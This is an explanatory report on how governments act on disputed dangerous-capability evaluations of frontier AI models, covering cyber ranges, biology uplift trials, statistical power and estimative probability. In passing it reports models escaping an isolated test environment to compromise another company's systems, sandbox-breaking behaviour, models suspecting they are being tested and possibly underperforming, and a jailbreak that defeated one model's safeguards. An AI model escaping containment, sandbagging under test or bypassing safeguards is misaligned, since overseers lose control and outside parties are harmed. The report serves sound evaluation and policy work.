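# How governments respond to contested dangerous-capability evaluations of AI systems

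## What a dangerous-capability evaluation tells a government

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini models are the usual examples. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether such a model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause serious harm. Most of these evaluations concern cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons. Developers run some before they release a model, private evaluators run others, and a few governments have set up public testing bodies. An evaluation is contested when other competent testers, or parties with an interest in the outcome, dispute its result, method or meaning. A government may have to decide whether to act before anyone has settled the dispute.

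In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, Carter Musheno of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, calls a capability dangerous when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". By that definition, an impressive skill can be harmless. For example, someone who uses a model to learn about uranium enrichment still needs centrifuges, and someone who uses one to write propaganda still needs an audience. The danger therefore depends on the user and the surroundings as well as on the model, but most testers have only the model to examine.

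### The kinds of test

The easiest kind to run is the question benchmark, a fixed set of questions that a computer can put to a model and mark. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, describes two from biology: LAB-Bench, with more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions on research skills, and a virology test of 322 questions about laboratory know-how, written by PhD-level virologists. Anyone with access can rerun a benchmark and compare this year's models with last year's. Benchmarks are meant to measure knowledge, but Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, note that models can often find the right option in a multiple-choice test by a shortcut. For cyberattacks, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) treats question benchmarks as useful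 for tracking a model through development but, on their own, as weak evidence of an attacker's skill.

Simulated tasks come closer to the harm. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model must break into a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. In a cyber range, it must work through a whole simulated network, one machine after another. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the government's testing body, built a range called The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network that the institute estimates would take a person about 20 hours. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that the Anthropic model was the first to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps per attempt.

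Results from a range can overstate or understate a model's ability. UK AISI's ranges are easier than many real targets because they have no human defenders or defensive software, and the model is not penalised for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but could not tell how the model would do against good defences. The results may also understate what the model can do, because the institute capped each attempt at 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) and performance was still rising at the cap. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that by May a newer version of the model had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10.

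In June 2026 *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a study of another set of simulated networks, still described frontier systems as not yet reliable autonomous attackers. Some evidence from real networks came in July, when OpenAI disclosed that models in one of its internal cyber evaluations had escaped their isolated test environment and, as CSIS recounts, compromised the production systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

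In expert red-teaming, specialists play the adversary and try to draw harmful help out of the model. They can follow up on promising responses, which no benchmark allows. The results depend heavily on who the specialists are and how much time they have. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) makes the more damaging criticism that these exercises tend to stop as soon as harmful content appears, and that the reports rarely include a baseline of what the same person could have done without the model. A red-team report can therefore show that a model will give a dangerous-looking answer without showing whether the answer added to what the person could already do.

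Evaluations still rely heavily on red-teaming, partly because the formal tests have become too easy for the models. In the biology findings of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the document that reports its test results, Anthropic judged that the underlying model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, found that the conclusion about novel weapons rests mostly on red-teamers, who saw the model fail at strategic judgement and expert-level ideas. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the system card, calls the evaluations at this level "largely vibe checks". Anthropic itself said it held its judgement with some uncertainty.

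Among these methods, only controlled trials with human participants directly measure uplift, the gain over the baseline that a model gives its user. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the model and compare their results. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest such trial in a physical laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt five laboratory tasks that together imitate the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. One group had the internet, and the other also had the leading models of summer 2025, with the developers' safety filters switched off. In the model group, 4 of 77 people completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 in the internet-only group.

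Despite this apparently negative result, the trial could have missed a real benefit from the models. Its designers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40% in the two groups, but so few people succeeded in either group that they calculated the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with the models did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. When Hong and colleagues pooled the data, their best estimate was a 1.4-fold improvement, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.6. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and the models it used are now well over a year old.

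The choice of task matters at least as much. CSIS compares this trial with a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Both findings can be right, because the study tested writing instructions while the trial tested carrying them out. A minister who hears only one of them will be misled. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) advises treating any single trial as evidence about one configuration of model, task and participants. It adds that the word "uplift" has no settled use, since OpenAI has applied it to the improvement of one model over another, with no human user in the comparison.

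### From a test result to a decision

Four separate steps lie between any of these tests and a government's action: a capability result, a judgement about safeguards, a threat assessment and a decision. Public debate tends to conflate them.

The capability result records what the model did under test. Developers produce most of these results. Anthropic says it ran most of its evaluations of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in-house, with some outside testing, including by the nonprofit evaluator METR. Public bodies also test models. In July 2026, UK AISI and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026) jointly tested the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Two competent teams can report different capabilities for the same model, often because they gave it different prompts, tools or time.

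A safeguard is a measure that stops a model from using or sharing a dangerous ability that it has. Evaluators test safeguards separately from the abilities themselves. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, were one model with two levels of safeguards. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 was the strongest model it had tested on cyber tasks, while Fable 5 performed about as well as an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, because its filters detected cyber requests and passed them to that older model. Judged by the Mythos score alone, Fable would seem far more dangerous than it is, as long as the filters hold. Testers look for ways around safeguards, known as jailbreaks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that UK AISI found a jailbreak that defeated the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and could not confirm whether OpenAI's later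 repairs worked.

A threat assessment describes who might use the capability, how they could use it and what damage would follow. Security and intelligence agencies are best placed to write one because they have information about hostile groups that AI companies lack. Developers include rough versions in their safety policies. OpenAI's threshold for biological risk, for instance, is based on how much a model helps a novice with basic technical training compared with the tools available in 2021. Zhang reviewed the twelve policies that frontier developers had published by April 2026 and found that four, from Cohere, Naver, Nvidia and xAI, gave no specific description of an attacker for either cyber or weapons risks. Without one, it is hard to say who could cause harm more easily with the model's help.

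The decision to release or restrict a model belongs first to its developer, then to ministers, presidents and the officials to whom they delegate. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted nine companies whose policies set out conditions for halting a release. Decisions also depend on costs, law, competitors and allies, which test results don't cover, so similar results can lead to different decisions even when nobody has misread them. GPT-5.5 finished the cyber test The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, close to the 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT, while Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to a small group of users.

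### What a government can do

A government's possible responses range roughly from mild to severe, and some are much easier to reverse than others.

| Response | What it involves | How easily the government can reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | The developer decides alone | Easily while the model stays on the developer's servers; not once people can download it |
| Asking for more tests | The developer or a testing body gathers further results | Easily; the cost is time |
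| Warning those at risk | Hospitals, utilities or software makers prepare | Partly; a correction is possible, but a false alarm weakens the next warning |
| Requesting a delay | The developer holds back a release voluntarily | Easily; the government drops the request |
| Limiting access | Only certain users or countries may use the model | Fairly easily in law; users bear the losses in the meantime |
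| Ordering withdrawal | The developer takes a released model out of service | Possible for a model on the developer's servers, but customers may not return |
| Suing or fining | A court or regulator penalises the developer | Slowly, through settlement or appeal |

Governments have more options in the upper half of this table than debate about bans suggests. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI*, point to two powers in the US Defense Production Act, a law on industry and national defence. One would let the president survey AI companies every quarter about their most capable models, including those used only internally. The other would let companies agree not to deploy models with certain capabilities and give them a defence against antitrust claims. Frazier and Rozenshtein also report that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had already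 warned operators of critical infrastructure to plan for running offline.

A government's options depend on how the developer releases the model. If users reach it through the developer's servers, the developer can tighten filters, cut off customers or shut it down. If the developer publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can copy and alter them, and nobody can recall them. A limit on access to an open-weight model therefore has to come before release to have much effect. Doing nothing is the mildest response, but it can't be reversed once the weights are published. Zhang notes that official bodies in Britain and the United States have recognised restricting such releases as one of the strongest safeguards available, but that no clear procedure exists for deciding when to do it.

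### The evidence dilemma

Governments face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma", because AI systems change quickly while evidence about their risks arrives slowly. A government that acts early may adopt ineffective or harmful measures and then find them hard to reverse. If it waits for conclusive evidence, people may be exposed to those risks in the meantime.

Early action can produce rules that miss later advances, as with rules based on how much computing power went into training a model. These rules made sense while larger training runs were the main way to improve models. Developers then found they could also improve results by letting a model use more computing power while it answers, which a training threshold does not measure.

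The danger of waiting is easiest to see with cyberattacks. In February 2026 UK AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks frontier models could complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend. Major legislation, by comparison, usually takes years. In July AISI found that the best open-weight models matched closed models from four to seven months earlier on cyber tasks. It cautioned that this did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the most recent jumps. If the gap held, a government that took a year to confirm a danger in a closed model could find that a comparable open-weight model was already free to download.

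More testing helps, but it may never produce the conclusive evidence a cautious minister would like to wait for. The machine-learning professor David Krueger told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026, as Zhang reports, that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. The same month, Anthropic acknowledged that, after extensive evaluation, it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. It expected that clearly ruling out such help with current methods might soon become difficult or impossible.

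## Why evaluators disagree about the same model

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards against help with biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic called this a precaution, because the model's test scores had risen so far that the company could no longer confidently rule out that it would help people with a basic scientific education develop such weapons. A month later Hong and colleagues gave Opus 4 and rival models to novices in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. On the main measure, they did no better than novices who had only the internet.

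A company can be unable to rule out a danger while a trial fails to detect it, and both results can be reported accurately. Many disputes about dangerous capabilities are like this, which becomes clear once readers know who ran each test, what they tested, who took part, and what the results were compared with.

### The trial of 153 novices

Researchers have tried to measure biological uplift since 2023. Hong and colleagues list early human studies by Soice and colleagues (2023), by Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) at RAND, a US research institute, and by Patwardhan and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI. The studies covered planning on paper and finding information. The RAND team found no statistically significant difference between attack plans made with AI and plans made with the internet alone. The models tested are now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

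The 2025 trial tested participants in a laboratory on five tasks: accurate pipetting, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The main outcome, registered in advance, was completing all of the middle three, which formed the core sequence. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The comparison group could search the web, watch videos and read forums, but the researchers blocked every AI tool they knew of, including the AI summaries on search engines.

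The completion rate was 5.2% with the models and 6.6% without them, a ratio of 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The data are therefore compatible with the models doing anything from cutting a novice's chance of success by about three-quarters to multiplying it by about two and a half.

The model group did better on other measures. In cell culture, 68.8% of the model group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the gap was 79.7% to 62.5%, which was significant. The model group also finished cell culture about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and on 21 of them, more people in the model group succeeded. These findings are suggestive at best. The researchers did not correct for testing several tasks at once, and regular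 attenders are a selected group. The steps within a task also depend on one another, which makes the result on 21 of 22 steps weaker evidence than it appears.

In the chat logs, the models gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often supplied wrong sequences and reagents for assembling DNA, which may partly explain why the benefit was small. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

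Hong and colleagues conclude that mid-2025 models gave novices a modest benefit at most, and that benchmark scores may overstate how much a model helps in the laboratory. They also warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. Their participants practised separate skills and never ran a whole project. People with more experience of AI, or with better tools built around the models, might have done better.

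### How much a small trial can detect

A study's power is its chance of detecting a real effect of a given size, and this study's power was low. Even if the models doubled a novice's chance of completing the core tasks, from 5% to 10%, a group of 76 people would average only about 4 successes without the models and 8 with them.

That gap is too small to count as significant on the test that Hong and colleagues used (a one-sided Fisher exact test at the 5% level). If 4 people succeed in the internet group, at least 12 must succeed in the model group, which happens only about 7% of the time if the model group's true success rate is 10%. If only 2 succeed in the internet group, 8 in the model group are enough, and at least that many succeed about half the time. Averaged over all possible results in the internet group, weighted by their probability, the trial's chance of detecting a real doubling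 (its power) is about 22%. To detect it 80% of the time, the researchers would have needed roughly 380 people per group, five times as many as they had.

A finding of "no significant difference" therefore does not rule out danger, though it is easy to present it that way in a political argument. The trial does provide evidence about larger effects. Subject experts and practised forecasters had predicted that 27% of the model group would complete the core tasks. If that had been the true rate, a result as low as 4 out of 77 would have been extremely unlikely. The result is strong evidence against the view that the models of summer 2025 could turn a typical novice into a competent virologist in eight weeks.

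Small samples are also a problem for tests that rely on experts. MCNAIR noted in its review of Claude Mythos 5.1 that only three experts had given feedback on the model's help with chemical weapons. Anthropic also runs a trial in which people write virology protocols with a model's help and graders count the critical failures. According to *Section 2*, a summary of one system card's risk evaluations, the average was 5.6 failures with Claude Opus 4.5, 6.6 with the newer Opus 4.6 and 4.3 with Mythos Preview. Opus 4.6 may have been a worse assistant than its predecessor, but chance or a different set of participants could produce the same pattern.

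### Unequal elicitation and different versions

Elicitation is the effort testers put into drawing out a model's full ability through prompts, tools and time. In one of Anthropic's biology tests, on designing RNA sequences, human experts had two to three hours, while the model had two hours of tool use and a million tokens. MCNAIR estimated that those tokens cost about $50 and that the humans had received 2 to 10 times more resources. If so, the comparison understates the model's ability. MCNAIR asked Anthropic to show how the score changes as the token budget grows, which would settle the question fairly cheaply.

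At the other extreme, four in ten novices in the laboratory trial's model group never uploaded an image, although the models could have examined photographs of their cells. It is unclear whether this held them back, since people who used the models more did not do better at cell culture. A trial with untrained users measures what those users get out of a model, which may be far less than a specialist could get.

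Evaluators sometimes disagree because they have tested different versions of a model. In spring 2026 some commentators argued that Anthropic had exaggerated the cyber abilities of Mythos Preview, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about as well. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, traced part of the dispute to two versions with the same name. Some of the published scores came from an early internal version that nobody outside Anthropic was going to use. The sceptics were right that this version was close to GPT-5.5, but Anthropic's partners received a stronger one in April. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks and estimated that the April version was about 7 months ahead of the trend (with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months), compared with 2 or 3 months for GPT-5.5.

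### Different baselines

Evaluators measure uplift against different baselines. The laboratory trial compared frontier models with the internet without AI, which is the right comparison for measuring what AI as a whole adds. But a government deciding whether to restrict a new model needs to know how much that model adds to the ones people can already use. This gain could be close to zero even if AI as a whole had made attacks much easier. The same question was central to the argument over the US restriction of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

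Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, judged Mythos Preview to be as capable as elite security researchers, but the lead maintainer of curl, a widely used and heavily audited piece of software, saw no evidence that it was better at finding flaws than earlier AI tools. According to Epoch AI, the model found one minor vulnerability in curl and raised four false alarms. Curl's maintainers had reportedly already run several AI code scanners on the program, so part of the disagreement may come from how many flaws earlier tools had left to find.

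### Different threat models

Anthropic calls its risk threshold for known biological and chemical weapons CB-1, and its threshold for novel ones CB-2. Hong and colleagues' trial of novices is relevant to CB-1 but hardly at all to CB-2. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes, and argues that access to a frontier model's raw abilities could accelerate them. People in such programmes already have basic laboratory skills, such as keeping cells alive, so a trial of novices reveals little about how much a model would help them.

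Anthropic has placed each of its strongest recent models above CB-1 and below CB-2, with varying confidence. In June 2026, it said that this was "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" in the case of Mythos 5, and that, without safeguards, the model could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers. In September, Anthropic put Claude Opus 5.5 in the same position. It differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across the biology tests and had not improved on several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2.

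Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among the changes since February. The older version covered AI that could "significantly help" attackers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The new version covers AI that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that now holds back novel weapons, according to the text reproduced by ConductAtlas, a site that records companies' policies. Anthropic accepts that its models may provide significant uplift to the relevant attackers but holds that they do not meet the new threshold. Someone who applied the old wording to the same evidence could reasonably conclude that the models had crossed the old threshold.

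The new wording is arguably better because it names a specific bottleneck, while "significantly help" is vague enough to cover a good search engine. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that the new wording covers only replacing experts and leaves out other ways a model could contribute. For example, a model might make a state's existing experts several times faster without being able to replace any of them. This gap seems serious if the attackers of most concern are states.

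The November judgement on Claude Mythos 5.2 drew a different kind of doubt. Anthropic had teams work with the model on demanding scenarios, including one on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). No team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic described "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" by the model, such as overrating the novelty of small variations on existing work. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz agreed that the model was probably below the CB-2 threshold. But he asked what score would have put it above the threshold, and was not convinced that the method would detect a step change in advance.

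His doubt has some force because the judgements rely on comparisons between models. Anthropic found a modest difference between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1, and the results for Mythos 5.2 were again a modest improvement. Several modest improvements can together cross a threshold even if no single one appears to. Capability could also jump suddenly. The case that the model is still below CB-2 rests on particular weaknesses, chiefly poor judgement about which ideas are worth pursuing, and a new training method or better tools around the model could remove one of them between rounds of testing.

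### Testing with or without safeguards

According to Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are, like the version 5 pair, one model with different safeguards. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable's filters pass most biology research tasks to the older Claude Opus 5. A tester who puts biology questions to Fable is therefore often measuring Opus 5 plus a filter. A tester with access to Mythos is measuring something closer to what someone could do after stealing the model or finding a reliable jailbreak. A government needs both results and needs to know which system produced each one.

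How strong the safeguards should be is also a matter of judgement. Opus 5 did slightly better than Mythos 5 on virology, yet Anthropic gave Opus 5 lighter biology filters than it gave Fable 5. In *Claude Opus 5*, Mowshowitz asked why Fable 5 then needed the heavier ones. Anthropic's explanation was that Opus 5 had other limitations, such as wasting effort on checking its own work and misjudging the scope of a task.

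Evaluators who test safeguards also assume that the safeguards are switched on. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on its human feedback platforms, where about 50,000 contractors generated some 133 million exchanges. The Next Web reports that the setting that turned off blocking also turned off logging. Anthropic later had a model screen every message that people had sent in that period. Sixty-two transcripts looked high-risk, not counting traffic from Anthropic's own teams and deliberate red-teaming. Staff read all 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company still raised its February assessment of the risk its models had posed from "very low" to "low". An outside evaluator who tested the public product during those months could have given the filters a fair and favourable report without knowing about the gap.

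### Outdated and contaminated tests

A benchmark can no longer separate two strong models when both score near the maximum. This was the other reason evaluators disagreed about Mythos Preview. Epoch AI reported in June 2026 that many of the benchmarks first used to compare it with GPT-5.5 were almost saturated, and that the gap only became visible on newer, harder ones such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym. The newer benchmarks also saturate quickly. By November, Mowshowitz described ExploitBench as essentially saturated.

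Estimates become very uncertain when a model's ability nears the limit of what a test can measure. METR measures models by the length of the tasks they complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long those tasks take humans. It put an early version of Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. People who quote opposite ends of that interval are describing models with very different abilities. Biology has a similar shortage of new tests. In its review of Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR found no new automated CB-2 tests from Anthropic since May.

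Contamination raises scores because a model may recall answers to test questions that were in its training data instead of working them out. Anthropic had an instance of Mythos 5 review a draft of the misalignment section of its August report, and the review included the criticism that some evaluations had leaked into training data. Anthropic called the criticism fair, according to The Next Web. The leak concerned that section and not the biology results, but it happened despite Anthropic's efforts to prevent it.

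A newer difficulty is that models increasingly suspect that they are being tested. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. The problem most directly affects tests of how models behave, but it could also affect capability tests if a model performed below its ability when it recognised one.

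### Interests that colour the reading

Anthropic builds its models, runs most of the tests on them and decides what the results mean. It can benefit from alarming results, which advertise a powerful product, and from reassuring ones, which allow it to sell that product. Suspicion alone is therefore not enough to tell whether its claims overstate or understate the danger. Outside review is more useful. METR, with access to some unpublished material, examined Anthropic's argument in February 2026 that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company had not adequately supported that conclusion. MCNAIR complained that Anthropic had disclosed no comparable outside assessment of Mythos 5.1 on biology.

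An evaluator's interests can most easily affect its judgment when the evidence falls close to a threshold. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that doubles the pace of its research. METR estimated a speed-up of about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3, for an internal model somewhat more advanced than Mythos 5.2. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 was below the threshold, and Mowshowitz called its reasoning motivated. According to Mowshowitz, the company stated in its stock-market filing the day after the release that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

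The laboratory trial also involved parties with an interest in its result. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. Staff from several AI companies helped design and run it. A null result suits those companies. But Hong and colleagues state that the funders had no authority over the design. They also registered the main outcome in advance and kept the people who assessed the samples from knowing which group had produced them. These precautions leave a funder little room to influence the result, and the trial's low statistical power is a better reason for caution than its funding.

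### Striking demonstrations without a baseline

Evaluators can over-read a null result, but they can also mistake an impressive performance for proof of uplift. In the tests of Mythos 5.2, 13 of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario said they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without the model, and 14 of 16 said the same in a scenario about rare earths. These are opinions, and checking them would have required a group working without the model. The laboratory trial had such a group, and its results give some reason to distrust people's impressions. Between the second and the eighth week, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while people who had it became less convinced that it did.

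The evidence from software is larger in scale but has the same gap. After Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected companies, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in credits for the search, and Epoch AI points out that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running them. The startup AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic showcased. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was a large advance in exploiting flaws, but that its advantage in finding them remains uncertain.

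Reports of real misuse also need careful interpretation. In September 2026, Anthropic described cases in which scientific researchers had used its models to develop biological weapons, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons*. Such cases are evidence that people with relevant training try to use models this way, which no laboratory test can establish. How far those people would have got without the model is a separate question.

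### Which disagreements more testing can settle

More testing can resolve disputes over versions, elicitation and sample size. Two teams can test the same version with the same budget and publish how the score changes as the budget rises. Researchers can repeat the laboratory trial with current models and 380 people per group, and add a third group that uses last year's models to answer the baseline question. But this research is slow. Hong and colleagues finished their sessions in August 2025 and published in February 2026, after the developers had released stronger models. A trial five times the size would probably take longer, so by the time a government gets a sound answer, few people may still be using the model tested.

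More testing would do little to settle the dispute over CB-2, because Anthropic and its critics largely accept the same results. They disagree about whether speeding up an expert matters as much as replacing one. Intelligence about actual weapons programmes could narrow that disagreement, since it might show whether those programmes lack experts or time. Where to place the burden of proof is a matter of values. Anthropic added safeguards to Opus 4 because it could not rule out a danger, but someone who wanted proof of harm first could have seen the same scores and decided not to add safeguards.

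The two kinds of dispute often occur together, and one way to separate them is to ask each side what result would change its mind. If both name the same experiment, it is worth running. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic has not made clear what biology score would have put Mythos 5.2 over the threshold.

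## When uncertain evidence justifies acting

When testers cannot settle a dispute about a model, they usually describe the danger to the government in words rather than numbers, saying that the model "could" help an attacker or that its developer "cannot rule out" that it would. To decide what to do, ministers need to know how probable the testers think the danger is, and how probable it must be before the benefits of acting outweigh the drawbacks. That threshold is often lower than people expect.

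### Words of estimative probability

In March 1951, US intelligence agencies warned that an attack on Yugoslavia by Soviet satellite states was "a serious possibility" that year. A few days later, the head of policy planning at the State Department asked Sherman Kent, a CIA official who had worked on the estimate, what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the policy planning head, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording with him what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

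Kent told this story in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), where he proposed a numerical range for each phrase. "Almost certain" meant 93%, give or take 6 points, and "probable" meant 75%, give or take 12. "Chances about even" covered 40% to 60%, "probably not" 20% to 40%, and "almost certainly not" 2% to 12%. Kent reserved "possible" for events to which analysts could not assign odds. He objected to "serious possibility" because the adjective implies odds without stating them.

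"Cannot rule out" means that something is possible, but doesn't indicate how likely it is. When Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help people develop weapons, a reader could have taken the chance to be 1% or 40%. Such a statement may be enough for a company choosing its own precautions, but a government weighing a burdensome restriction needs to know which figure is closer.

Vague wording can also mislead governments into acting. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues recount how the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave the plan for the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba about a 30% chance of success. The Chiefs told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance", and he took this to mean the odds were favourable.

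Many of Kent's colleagues, whom he called "poets", resisted his scheme. They argued, in part, that numbers would give a false impression of precision. This view is still common, and in 2015 the US Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts not to express likelihood in percentages.

### Likelihood and confidence

Likelihood is how probable an analyst thinks something is, and confidence is how sound the basis for that judgment is. A pollster who has studied an election closely and a tourist who knows nothing about it might both give a candidate a 50% chance, but only the pollster would have a sound basis for that estimate.

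Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, argue that "confidence" mixes up three things: the reliability of the evidence, the range of opinion that reasonable analysts could hold, and "responsiveness", or how far the estimate might move if analysts gathered more information. An AI evaluation could do well on one and badly on another. For example, a testing body might have excellent data from a cyber range while its experts disagree about what the data imply for defended networks.

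The reliability of evidence matters politically even when it does not change the estimated probability of a threat. In 2007 the CIA told President George W. Bush that Syria was building a nuclear reactor at al-Kibar. Michael Hayden, the CIA director, later wrote that he had no doubt the reactor was part of a weapons programme. But his analysts had not found the other parts of such a programme, so he could offer that judgement only with low confidence. Bush decided not to strike, on the ground that his policy of pre-emption required an imminent threat.

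In standard decision theory, a 90% chance counts the same whether it comes from strong evidence or a strong hunch. But many people think it wrong for a government to harm someone on a hunch, which is why courts exclude hearsay. A company could fairly object if a government restricted its product on that basis.

### The estimates given to President Obama

In spring 2011, President Obama had to decide whether to raid a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, where Osama bin Laden might be living. The leader of the CIA team hunting bin Laden put the chance as high as 95%. Michael Morell, a senior CIA official, said 60%. Most of those present put it at about 80%, and a few at 40% or even 30%. Obama complained that the discussion gave him "not more certainty but more confusion", and reportedly settled on 50/50.

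Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, argue that the logical way to combine differing probability estimates is to average them, giving more weight to the more credible ones. If one urn has 40% red marbles and another has 80%, and you draw a marble from one of them without knowing which, your chance of drawing red is 60%, the average of the two. If you thought the 80% figure was twice as credible as the 40% figure, the weighted average would be 67%. For a decision-maker who considers estimates of 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% equally credible, the average is 69%.

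The estimates were probably not equally credible. The lowest came from a "Red Team" told to question the evidence, so Friedman and Zeckhauser would give it less weight. The other three average 78%. The team leader might have been too attached to the case, and Morell said his experience with Iraq's supposed weapons had made him wary. Obama's 50/50 gave the low estimates more influence than these considerations seem to justify.

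*The Point Of Probabilities*, an essay on the economist John Kay's website, rejects this reading and argues that Obama meant he had to decide without knowing whether bin Laden was there, not that the odds were even. That may well be what he meant, but ordering the raid still only made sense if he thought bin Laden's presence likely enough to justify the risk. If 50% was enough, then 69% was too, and the confusion made no difference to the decision. It would have mattered if he had needed, say, 60%. Bin Laden was in the compound, but a single outcome cannot show which estimate was best.

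Averaging is reasonable only when the analysts have all seen the same evidence, as Morell said they had in this case. Friedman and Zeckhauser give an example of two analysts who have not. Both start with a 5% chance that a country will attack its neighbour. One learns of secret arms imports and goes up to 30%, while the other learns of unannounced air exercises and goes up to 40%. Someone who knew both facts should go higher than either analyst, to 84% if the facts are independent pieces of evidence. AI evaluators who have run different tests are more like these two analysts than like Obama's advisers.

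### What officials do with numbers

A common worry is that numbers make guesses look scientific and so encourage rash action. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser tested this in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017) with 407 national security officials, most of them mid-career US military officers, and 3,017 people recruited online. In one experiment, participants read about decisions such as whether to attempt a hostage rescue. Some read that the hostages were "likely" to be at a compound, and others that the chance was 65%. They then rated their support for acting and for waiting for more information on seven-point scales.

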